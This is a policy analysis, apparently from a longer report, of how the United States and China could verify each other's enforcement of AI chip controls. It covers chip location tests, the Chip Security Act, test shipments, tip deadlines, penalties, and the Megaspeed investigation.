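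Location tests require less control over the chip, but they still raise the question of who receives the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would measure its distance from a landmark server and prove that it was "in an allowable area" without revealing where. This might reassure governments that don't want rivals to map their data centres. Each co-enforcer could also run its own landmark servers, so neither would depend on the other's measurements. But Beijing would still have to trust that an American company had given every chip a unique key and kept no copies, because signal timing alone cannot show this.

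China has already objected to suspected controls in American chips. In 2025, while Congress was considering location tracking, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its processors. According to Transformer, Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system) and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies to locate it requires neither. An expiring licence, however, does create a kill switch, even if everyone knows about it, because the chip stops when a foreign regulator withholds permission. China might accept this as part of a treaty that gave it equal control, but it would have little reason to accept it from Nvidia and the Commerce Department alone.

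### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, members of both parties sponsored a House version, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill tells the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether advanced chips have been diverted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, lists four options:

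- periodic audits or stocktakes at the approved site,
- periodic certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips,
- timed replies to a landmark server, and
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

Only the timed replies would clearly replace human diligence with a measurement. Audits and certificates depend on how hard the auditor looks and how honest the company is, so a foreign government would again be judging the effort and honesty of others. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and advance notice would give owners time to move chips.

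Rehman, a layperson, quotes the committee's text of March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. Within the same year, the department must issue a rule requiring companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm, including those with signs of tampering. The department has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chooses to require them, up to two more years to do so. They might therefore arrive four years after enactment. The department may, but need not, keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without one, a verifier would find it hard to tell whether a chip was in the wrong place.

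By 3 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Its supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always approves. The Senate's version included it in November, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

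The chip industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account and adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

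Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's own products give his account some support. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than the 140,000 or so that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024, and around 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. The tool is good evidence that Nvidia can locate chips for customers who cooperate, but little evidence that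 it can locate the chips of customers who try to deceive it.

Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry groups also argue compulsory tracking would discourage exports and help Chinese competitors. This is a serious objection for an agreement on third parties, because each buyer who switched to untracked chips would leave the system. The objection would be much weaker if China required the same functions in its own exports.

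The Act would locate chips but not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that regulators should also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. Neither measure would automatically help Beijing judge American enforcement. The Act's reports would go to BIS, so Beijing could use them to prove that American officials knew about a diversion only if Washington agreed to share them.

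### What officials would still have to do

Hardware would help most with interdicting chips, but Avellar notes that the method cannot detect diversion in transit, because chips cannot respond to a server while they are in a ship or a warehouse. A failed test also doesn't prove that a chip has moved, so officers have to find out whether it has and, if so, where it went. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Location records could show which of these customers a chip was last seen with, but investigators would have to trace it from there.

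Shutting off cloud access is harder to automate because the chips are where they should be. If a forbidden developer rents 5,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia, every chip passes its location test. Signed records might show an unusually large job, but not who ordered it. A regulator could refuse to renew the data centre's licences, but that would also cut off its honest customers. Someone has to make the cloud company check identities and close the forbidden developer's account. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

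More detailed records of what chips are doing could help, but they would alarm customers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* reports that a technology trade association objected when a version of the act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". The association warned that foreign buyers would worry about privacy if companies might have to tell the American government what tasks ran on their chips. A narrower rule could require records only of the total computing each customer buys. But a developer could rent under ten names from ten companies, and officials would have to work out that the names belonged to the same customer.

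A signed location record may be useful evidence in court, but a prosecutor still has to decide to open a case, and a foreign government still has to agree to extradite a suspect. The investigation of Megaspeed, which says it obeys the law, is an example. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, but that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. A location test might have shown sooner whether the chips were still where they belonged. The Justice Department would still have to establish who moved any missing chips and who knew, and then decide whether to charge anyone.

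## Joint operations, agreed tests and penalties for neglect

A government seldom has to explain to anyone abroad why its investigators dropped a case. Two states that enforce AI rules together could agree to change that. They could place officers in each other's investigations, answer each other's tips by a deadline, and try to smuggle test shipments past each other's customs. They could also agree in advance on penalties for a government that does badly.

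A verifier that relies on official records has to interpret figures that its partner collected for other purposes. With joint operations and agreed tests, it would choose what to measure and would often know the right answer beforehand. For example, a government that sends ten test shipments knows how many its partner should catch, whereas nobody knows how many shipments smugglers attempt in a year. Washington and Beijing have agreed to none of these procedures for AI chips, so the performance figures in the examples that follow are invented.

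### Officers inside each other's investigations

A liaison officer is an official whom one government posts to another's police or customs service. The officer passes on information and asks questions, but the host service runs the cases. In a joint team, investigators from both countries work on the same case and share the evidence.

Either arrangement would let a co-enforcer see decisions that never reach a court. Suppose Chinese police suspect a broker in Shenzhen of selling 400 smuggled chips. An American on the team would know when the police opened the file, how many people worked on it, whether they asked for the broker's bank records, and who decided to stop. If superiors moved four of the five investigators to a minerals case, he would see them leave and could ask why, while officials in Washington could not tell the case from any other that produced no charges.

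The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains something similar. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction and bring it into a declared facility. Many of these clusters belong to private companies, so the government would be policing its own residents. Foreign inspectors would check documents and inventories and accompany the domestic authorities during inspections and transfers. Governments would have to announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, so an inspector who found an unannounced transfer would know something was wrong even if the paperwork looked good.

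Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough if a country "could purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts". For further assurance, they turn to intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which a government can use when it suspects a violation. Their draft gives an Executive Council the power to approve such inspections. The council's first members are the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. Read on its own, the consensus rule would let a government block an inspection that might embarrass it. Its partner could still use satellites and spies, which the draft explicitly allows, but these are more useful for finding a building than for learning why the police never visited it.

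A host could also stage an investigation for its guests, showing them a few energetic teams while handling sensitive cases elsewhere. The guests would therefore need to choose some of the cases themselves. They could pick at random from the register of incoming leads and follow up every lead that came from their own government, since the host could not deny receiving those.

Joint teams would also need a common list of offences, because an American officer cannot fault Chinese police for failing to investigate something that is not a crime in China.

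### Tips with a deadline

The number of seizures depends on how much people try to smuggle, whereas the time between a tip and a search depends mostly on the officers who receive the tip. Suppose American intelligence learns that a container due in the port of Ningbo holds 200 smuggled H100s. An official sends the container number and the consignee's name through a shared system, which records the time and gives both governments a copy. The agreement sets a deadline based on how quickly the evidence could disappear, perhaps 48 hours for a container in port and two weeks for a cloud customer's account. By the deadline, the recipient must report that it seized the chips, searched and found none, or needs more time for a stated reason.

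A few tips could be enough to expose an unresponsive partner. If a diligent customs service meets the deadline 80% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of meeting four or fewer deadlines out of ten, compared with an 85% chance for a service that meets only 30% of its deadlines. American officials could already make one such measurement for drugs, because they know when they gave Chinese authorities the information that led to the 21 arrests of August 2026.

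A report that officers searched and found nothing is harder to judge, because the tip may have been wrong. Photographs of the open container would help, as would a liaison officer at the search. The state that sent the tip could also plant the chips itself. If American agents had hidden 20 chips in the container, they would know that anyone who reported finding none had searched carelessly, lied, or never opened it.

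A government could answer every tip on time yet never look for smugglers on its own, so its record on tips measures only part of what it promised. The sender could also abuse the system by sending hundreds of vague tips to make its partner look slow. A monthly limit would discourage this, especially if the two governments also counted how many of each other's tips proved correct.

### Test shipments

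To find out whether customs officers catch chips without a tip, a co-enforcer could send some chips of its own. Both governments would agree to the tests in principle, but only the sender would know when and where they took place. The procedure might have four steps:

1. The treaty allows each government ten tests a year, limits them to certain kinds of places, such as container ports and airports, and protects the couriers from prosecution.
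2. At the start of the year, a small group of officials writes a file on each planned test, with the route, the contents and the false papers. They compute a *hash* of each file and give the ten hashes to the partner. A hash is a short code that reveals practically nothing about a file but no longer matches it if anyone alters the file.
3. Agents send the packages during the year, using the methods that smugglers use.
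4. At the end of the year, the sender hands over the files, and the two governments compare them with the partner's seizure records.

The hashes prevent the sender from leaving out tests that its partner passed, because the partner holds ten hashes and can demand ten files. If customs officers arrest a courier, the sender can also use the hashes to prove that he was carrying out a test and wasn't smuggling chips for his government. The packages don't need to contain working chips, because an officer has to find a package before he can notice that its chips are dead.

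If customs catches a share *c* of smuggled shipments, and each test is independent of the others, the chance that it misses *n* tests in a row is

(1 − c)ⁿ

A diligent partner that catches 30% of shipments has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of missing ten in a row, while a partner that has stopped trying and catches 5% has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). The table gives the probabilities of the other possible results and shows how confident a government that began 80% confident in its partner would be after each result.

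| Tests caught out of ten | Chance if the partner catches 30% | Chance if it catches 5% | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 60% | 16% |
| One | 12% | 32% | 61% |
| Two | 23% | 7% | 93% |
| Three or more | 62% | 1% | Over 99% |

Ten missed tests are far stronger evidence than a year with a leak, which lowered confidence only from 80% to 67% in the earlier example. This is because the verifier knows how many packages there were and can repeat the test ten times in a year.

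With ten tests a year, even a diligent partner would have about a 25% chance of catching nothing in at least one year out of ten. The governments could therefore wait for two such years in a row before imposing a penalty. A diligent partner would miss all 20 tests less than 0.1% of the time, but a partner that caught only 5% would also escape the penalty about 64% of the time.

Tests are much worse at detecting a small reduction in effort. A verifier would need about 200 tests to tell a partner that catches 30% of shipments from one that catches 20%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The verifier would also learn little from tests if even diligent officers rarely found chips. If diligence meant catching 5% of shipments and neglect meant catching 1%, a diligent partner would miss ten in a row 60% of the time and a negligent one 90% of the time.

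The two governments would first have to find out what a diligent customs service can achieve. Each could run the same tests on its own officers and share the results. They could then write a minimum catch rate into the agreement, giving them a numerical standard for enforcement effort that they would otherwise lack. Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits in treaties prevent disputes over what vaguer words mean. But a target would also encourage customs officers to concentrate on the kinds of package used in the tests, so whoever sends the test packages would have to keep varying them.

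Cloud companies would be easy to test. An agent could pose as a start-up with a forbidden owner and ask to rent 1,000 H100s. If the company accepted, the tester could report it to the partner and time the partner's response. Prosecutors would be much harder to test because a government cannot ask a court to try a fictitious smuggler, so a co-enforcer would have to rely on joint teams and real cases.

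A partner that wanted to shirk would try to recognise the tests, perhaps by watching the sender's agents or by noticing that test packages all came from a company founded the month before. Even limited success would help it a lot. If it identified one test package in five, seized all of those, and caught 5% of the rest, it would catch 24% of the tests, nearly as many as a diligent partner, and would miss all ten only 6% of the time.

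The sender could make its tests harder to recognize by buying space from freight companies that smugglers use and by telling very few people. The best protection is that a partner can safely ignore real smugglers only if it can identify the tests without opening them. If its officers have to open suspicious packages to find the tests, they are already doing the inspections it wanted to avoid. The sender could also compare the test results with other evidence. If the partner caught nine tests out of ten while smuggled chips stayed cheap and plentiful, it probably knew which packages were tests.

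### A warning to countries that "tolerate evasion"

The United States already threatens to penalise governments that fail to police AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, announced that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The department would consider restricting imports from such a country, requiring new licences for advanced chips sent there, or lowering the country's status under American export controls. It might also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

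The rule restricts chip rentals by companies based in China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate *total processing performance*. This is each chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with, added up across all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country.

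At 40% of top speed, 758 H100s would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run. They would use less than a megawatt of power, far below what satellite searches can reliably find. Officials enforcing the rule would therefore depend heavily on what data centre operators know about their customers.

The rule requires exporters to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before the sale. Co-enforcers could adopt the same principle for tips. The burden would then be on a government that missed a deadline to show that it had tried to act.

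Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A country that BIS accused of tolerating evasion could therefore be added fairly quickly.

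The warning does not define toleration. A government might tolerate evasion by ignoring a specific tip or by understaffing its customs service, and American officials might also infer toleration from a large number of smuggled chips alone. The rule does give criteria for a related decision, the review of licence applications for the five countries. BIS will consider how effective their export controls are and how well they coordinate with it on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). These criteria can conflict, because a government with a very busy port might answer every American request and still have ineffective controls.

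On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods. Its findings on Vietnam included "encouragement of or failure to address" the rerouting of goods from other countries, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). If BIS also grouped encouragement with inaction in chip cases, it would not have to establish whether a government had been unwilling or unable to stop the smugglers. But a country that expected the same penalty either way would gain little by showing that it had tried.

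The two governments could use timed tips to define toleration more clearly, for example as failing to answer three well-documented tips in a year without a good reason. A country would then know in advance what it had to do, and an outsider could check whether an accusation of toleration was fair.

The same rule also shows how hard it is to judge American effort. Foreign data centres that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other governments can then watch what BIS does about data centres that ignored the deadline.

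If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does little, one possible explanation is that it dislikes a rule that others wrote. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. Another possible explanation is that BIS fears losing in court. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to expand its powers.

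### Penalties between equals

Washington can threaten Malaysia because Malaysia needs American chips and the American market much more than the United States needs Malaysia. China can retaliate, as its Commerce Ministry threatened to do over the November rule.

Suppose lax enforcement in another country does the United States 3 units of harm a year. If restricting chip sales to Malaysia costs American companies 1 unit, the penalty is worthwhile once it has produced four months of better enforcement. If the same step against China costs 4 units in lost sales and 8 in retaliation, it has to produce four years of better enforcement. Chinese officials can do the same calculation, so they would have reason to doubt that the United States would carry out the threat.

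Even so, Washington threatens China with economic penalties. Its tariff proposals of 25 November include an alternative rate of up to 40% for China, which it could impose if it found consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. Until it imposes that rate and Beijing responds, the proposal is weak evidence that such a threat would change how Chinese customs officers work.

Smaller penalties would be more credible, particularly if the governments agreed on them before anyone had failed. One might come from Scher and colleagues' draft, under which a member could sell chip-making equipment to another only if the whole Executive Council consented. The Council's decision would depend partly on the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment. If Chinese customs missed 20 test shipments in a row, Washington could refuse consent until the results improved. This penalty would hurt China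 more, because China depends more on foreign chip-making equipment than the United States depends on Chinese equipment. Beijing would probably ask for a similar power over something that American industry needs, such as strategic minerals.

The easiest penalty to impose would be closer inspection. A government that failed a round of tests might have to accept 30 tests the next year instead of ten, and a joint team at the port where most packages got through. The other government would lose little by imposing this, so the threat would be believable. It would also do less harm if the accused government had been unlucky, because the extra tests would help to clear it. A partner that caught 30% of shipments would miss every shipment in a round of 30 tests about once in 44,000 rounds.

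A refusal to allow closer inspection would also be much easier to interpret than a failed test. A government that kept the joint team out of the port would be openly breaking a specific promise, much as it would by closing a declared data centre to inspectors.

### Secrets that enforcement would expose

Governments' strongest reason to refuse these procedures is that inspectors learn more than whether their hosts are keeping an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can show an enemy what to attack. If no arrangement can verify compliance without exposing too much, states keep arming even though a deal would leave them better off. One of their cases is Iraq, whose government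 had reason after the 1991 Gulf War to fear how the United States would use what inspectors found.

Enforcement involves different secrets, but governments guard them just as closely. An American officer who joined a Chinese investigation of a chip broker might learn which Chinese laboratories had been buying from him, and BIS could then put them on the Entity List. The officer might also learn how Chinese security services follow money and read messages, methods they also use to catch American spies. The United States would take similar risks whenever it shared a tip. If its intelligence agencies warned Beijing about a container in Ningbo, Chinese officials could ask how the agencies knew and look for the informant.

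Co-enforcers could reduce these risks by checking what the police achieve without watching how they do it. A test shipment reveals whether a package got through, but not whether officers used a scanner, a dog or an informant to find it. A tip reveals more, but the sender can leave out its source and wait until several people could have known the information. Automatic reports from chips would be safer still, as they involve no informant. Joint teams expose the most, so governments might accept them only for agreed cases, such as smuggling through third countries when neither side's own laboratories were the buyers.

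Arms control treaties have made similar compromises. Scher and colleagues describe how American and Soviet inspectors monitored former missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Inspectors at the perimeter could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the vehicles or the factories. The draft AI treaty would likewise let sensitive data centres rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors.

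That reply works less well for enforcement than for missiles, because a missile is a large object that has to leave through a gate, while neglect may consist of a conversation between a minister and a prosecutor. Limiting joint teams to uncontroversial cases would protect both governments' secrets, but it would also keep the teams away from the companies that a shirking government most wanted to protect. Even test results are sensitive, because if ten American packages all got through the same Chinese port, American intelligence would have found a good route for smuggling other things into China.

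### Penalties and honest reports

Penalties for leaks could also lead governments to hide the leaks. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a government that discovered a forbidden training run in its territory to stop the run and report it. If a report led to punishment, the government might stop the run without reporting it. This would remove the immediate danger, but the other government would never learn how the smugglers had obtained their chips and could not close the same route on its own side.

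Suppose a government receives a penalty of 10 if it reports a leak, and a penalty of 30 if it hides one and its partner finds out, which happens one time in five. The average penalty for hiding a leak is then 6, so the government will hide it. To make reporting the better choice, the agreement would have to raise the penalty for concealment above 50 or reduce the penalty for a reported leak below 6. Very large penalties are hard to believe between equals, so it would be better to remove the penalty for leaks that a government finds and reports itself.

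American companies now face a version of this problem. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that an older rule already restricted exports to data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it advises companies that broke the rule to disclose this voluntarily. Some of them may have relied on BIS's earlier advice that its regulations did not cover computing services, and now have to decide whether to confess to something they thought was legal. Governments would be similarly reluctant to disclose old leaks if co-enforcers judged them by new standards, so an agreement would do better to apply penalties only to conduct after it took effect.

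An amnesty for reported leaks could be too generous, because a government might protect a smuggler for a year and report him just before its partner found out. The agreement could withhold the amnesty if the partner had already sent a tip, and require the reporting government to let a joint team examine how the leak happened. Neither condition would punish an honest government that had missed a clever smuggler.

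Officials who never search for leaks have none to report or conceal, so changing the penalties for reporting leaks would hardly affect them. But they would still miss test shipments and deadlines for responding to tips. Penalties for failing to respond are therefore safer than penalties for leaks. A government that does its enforcement work can avoid them even if some smugglers get past it.

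## Telling deliberate neglect from weakness

A government that misses deadlines and lets test shipments through may not want to enforce the rules, or it may be unable to. The best-known case for assuming inability is *On Compliance* (1993), by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. They argue that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that most violations happen because the treaty is vague, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the promised changes take years. Capacity matters most when a treaty is meant to change what private people do, because the government then has to pass laws, train inspectors and find offenders. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer clearer rules and practical help to sanctions.

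George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that governments comply with most treaties partly because those treaties require little that they would not do anyway. Governments are more tempted to cheat when a treaty requires real sacrifices. Under an AI agreement, each government would spend money and lose political support policing its own companies for a rival's benefit, so its partner would have less reason to assume good faith.

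The argument from incapacity also fits poor countries better than the United States or China. BIS may be short of inspectors this year, but Congress can pay for more, and a shortage that lasts through three budgets is largely a choice. A government can even cause its own incapacity. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) cites anonymous sources who described BIS in August 2025 as nearly paralysed after it pushed out experts and lost staff through buyouts and resignations. The Commerce Department replied that it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications. If the sources were right, a delay that year could have come from a real staff shortage that the government itself had caused.

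American officials have also had to guess at China's reasons. In June 2025 Bessent complained that China was withholding rare earths it had agreed to release. "Maybe it's a glitch in the Chinese system. Maybe it's intentional," he said, according to Dawn's *US-China trade row could ease after Trump-Xi talks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already concluded that the delay was intentional, and accused China of "slow-rolling the deal".

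### Sponsors that pose as hosts

Political scientists have modelled a similar problem in research on terrorism. In *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues (2016) consider a government attacked by terrorists based in a foreign state. That state may be a *sponsor*, which wants the terrorists to succeed, or a *host*, which wants them to fail but may be too weak to stop them. The government sees the attacks but cannot tell which kind of state it faces. It wants to impose sanctions on a sponsor, but sanctions would leave a host with fewer resources to fight the terrorists.

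The best clue is the foreign state's capacity, *b*, which runs from 1 for a weak state to 2 for a strong one. If the terrorists would succeed with probability *p* on their own, a sponsor raises this to *bp* and a host lowers it to *p/b*. Sanctions reduce a sponsored group's chances to (*b* − 1)*p* but raise a hosted group's chances to *p*/(*b* − 1). They also cost the government that imposes them *bφ*, where *φ* measures the value of trade between the two countries. This cost rises with *b* because trade with a more capable state is worth more.

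Two thresholds follow:

- Sponsorship costs the foreign state *k*, so it is worthwhile only if *bp* is greater than *k*. A state whose capacity is below *k/p* is therefore probably a host.
- Sanctions reduce a sponsored group's chances by *bp* − (*b* − 1)*p*, which is simply *p*. They are worth their cost only if *p* is greater than *bφ*, so a government will tolerate even an obvious sponsor if its capacity is above *p/φ*.

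Bapat and colleagues illustrate the model with *p* = 0.3, *k* = 0.35 and *φ* = 0.18, which puts the thresholds at about 1.17 and 1.67. Only states with a capacity between these thresholds risk sanctions. If a state with a capacity of 1.5 is a sponsor, sanctions cut the terrorists' chances from 45% to 15%, and the government gains 0.03 after subtracting 0.27 for lost trade. If the state is a host, sanctions raise the terrorists' chances from 20% to 60%, and the government loses 0.67, including the lost trade. The government would have to be about 96% sure that the state was a sponsor before sanctions made sense.

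A moderately strong state that sponsors militants therefore has good reason to look like one that is struggling to control them. Pakistan under Pervez Musharraf could have been either. Thousands of its soldiers died fighting the Taliban, and Musharraf survived several assassination attempts. Yet, as Bapat and colleagues describe, Pakistani officials appear to have warned al-Qaeda of planned American drone strikes, and the intelligence service sheltered militants near the Afghan border.

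Bapat and colleagues tested the model using data on American sanctions from 1970 to 2005, covering 85 countries where terrorists had attacked American interests. Countries of middling capacity were the most likely to be sanctioned, and the number of attacks made no significant difference. This is evidence about whom Washington punished, but not about whether it identified the sponsors correctly. The data also leave out the major powers.

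The United States and China both have high capacity, so the model implies that each would readily suspect the other of shirking but seldom punish it. However, capacity is a poorer clue to shirking than to sponsorship. Weak states look innocent in the model because they would lose more than they gained by supporting terrorists, whereas ignoring smugglers saves money. A strong state can also be weak at one job, as the United States was when BIS had a single officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. A verifier needs to know what a particular customs post or prosecutor's office can do, and national wealth is only a rough guide to that.

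### Six disguises for neglect

A government that deliberately neglects enforcement will want its failures to look like caution, bad luck or a lack of money. Honest governments also do each of the things that such a government usually does to give that impression.

| What the partner sees | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| A few showcase prosecutions | Prosecutors choose strong cases that deter others | Whether they go on to pursue the suppliers and buyers in those cases |
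| A slow investigation | The evidence is abroad or encrypted | The date of every request, interview and search, compared with similar cases |
| Police arrive to find the chips gone, as if someone had warned the smugglers | The smugglers were moving anyway, or bribed an officer | Whether this happens less when fewer officials know about a raid |
| A reading of the rules so narrow that the conduct is legal | The rule is vague, and courts punish officials who overreach | How officials read similar rules, and whether they ask for clearer ones |
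| Favoured firms that never face inspection | Other firms look riskier | How officials treat less well-connected firms with the same warning signs |
| A plea that the agency lacks staff | It does | What the same staff do about other crimes, and what happens when help arrives |

Most of this evidence relies on comparison, because a weak agency should fail fairly evenly, while an agency that wants to protect someone has to fail selectively. Suppose chips at 20 firms stop responding to location tests, and officials visit 15 of the firms but none of the four with ties to a minister. A random choice of 15 would miss all four only about once in a thousand times. The agency might have a good reason for skipping those four, such as an undercover investigation, but it would have to explain that reason.

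Comparing raids can also suggest where a warning came from. Suppose police find the chips gone in eight of ten raids that a ministry approved in advance, but in only two of ten that a local commander ordered on the day. Somebody in the ministry is probably tipping off the smugglers. That person may be a bribed clerk acting without the government's knowledge, so the government's response is better evidence of its intentions than the failed raids are. A government that wanted the raids to succeed would look for the source of the leak and tell fewer people about the next raid.

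Agencies sometimes read the law narrowly in good faith. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its regulations did not cover computing services, but it also supported a bill that would give it the power to regulate them. An agency looking for an excuse not to act would have been less likely to support the bill.

A lack of resources is the easiest excuse to test, because the other state can offer help. Chayes and Chayes recommend assistance as a remedy for incapacity, and it also lets a verifier check whether incapacity was the problem. Money alone would prove little. Pakistan accepted billions of dollars in American aid, and Bapat and colleagues think a sponsor in its position could have passed some of it to the Taliban. Help with a specific task would be more revealing. If the United States paid for more inspectors at a Chinese port and customs there still caught only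 5% of test shipments, a shortage of staff was probably not the main problem. If the share rose to 30%, the excuse was honest. A government might also refuse a rival's help for security reasons, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of deliberate neglect than help that made no difference.

### The Megaspeed case

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and cabinet members disagree over whether the Commerce Department was slow to restrict it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and claims that inspections by BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. The Commerce and Justice departments gave the early dates in the case in a joint statement, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises.

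- *2024:* Commerce opens an investigation after its own monitoring turns up suspicious activity.
- *May 2025:* Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- *June 2025:* Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sale list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive. The Justice Department then takes over the lead in a criminal investigation.
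- *August 2025:* Nvidia contacts the Commerce investigators directly and asks for a meeting, according to a Commerce official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*.
- *October 2025:* Commerce makes its last additions to the Entity List for more than a year.
- *13 November 2026:* Bessent says on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he adds, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*.
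- *16 November 2026:* The Commerce and Justice departments publish their joint statement.
- *23 November 2026:* Commerce adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List.

In the joint statement, the departments promised to bring "the full extent of the law" against Megaspeed for any crimes. They announced no charges against it, but noted that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations. They also praised Lutnick's work, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. They did not mention the Entity List, the subject of Bessent's complaint. The praise is weak evidence, but the dates are stronger because Singapore's police took part in the inspection and could contradict a false account of it.

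The delay may have an innocent explanation. A listing can spoil a criminal investigation by warning the suspect, but Megaspeed must have known by June 2025 that it was under suspicion, because inspectors had come to its premises. Prosecutors might still have wanted to keep it cooperative. A staff shortage probably did not cause the delay, despite the reports of turmoil at BIS, because Commerce listed all seven companies ten days after Bessent's complaint.

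Commerce also did not need proof that anyone had diverted chips. It based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule. Officials could probably have made the same finding much earlier, unless new evidence arrived in November.

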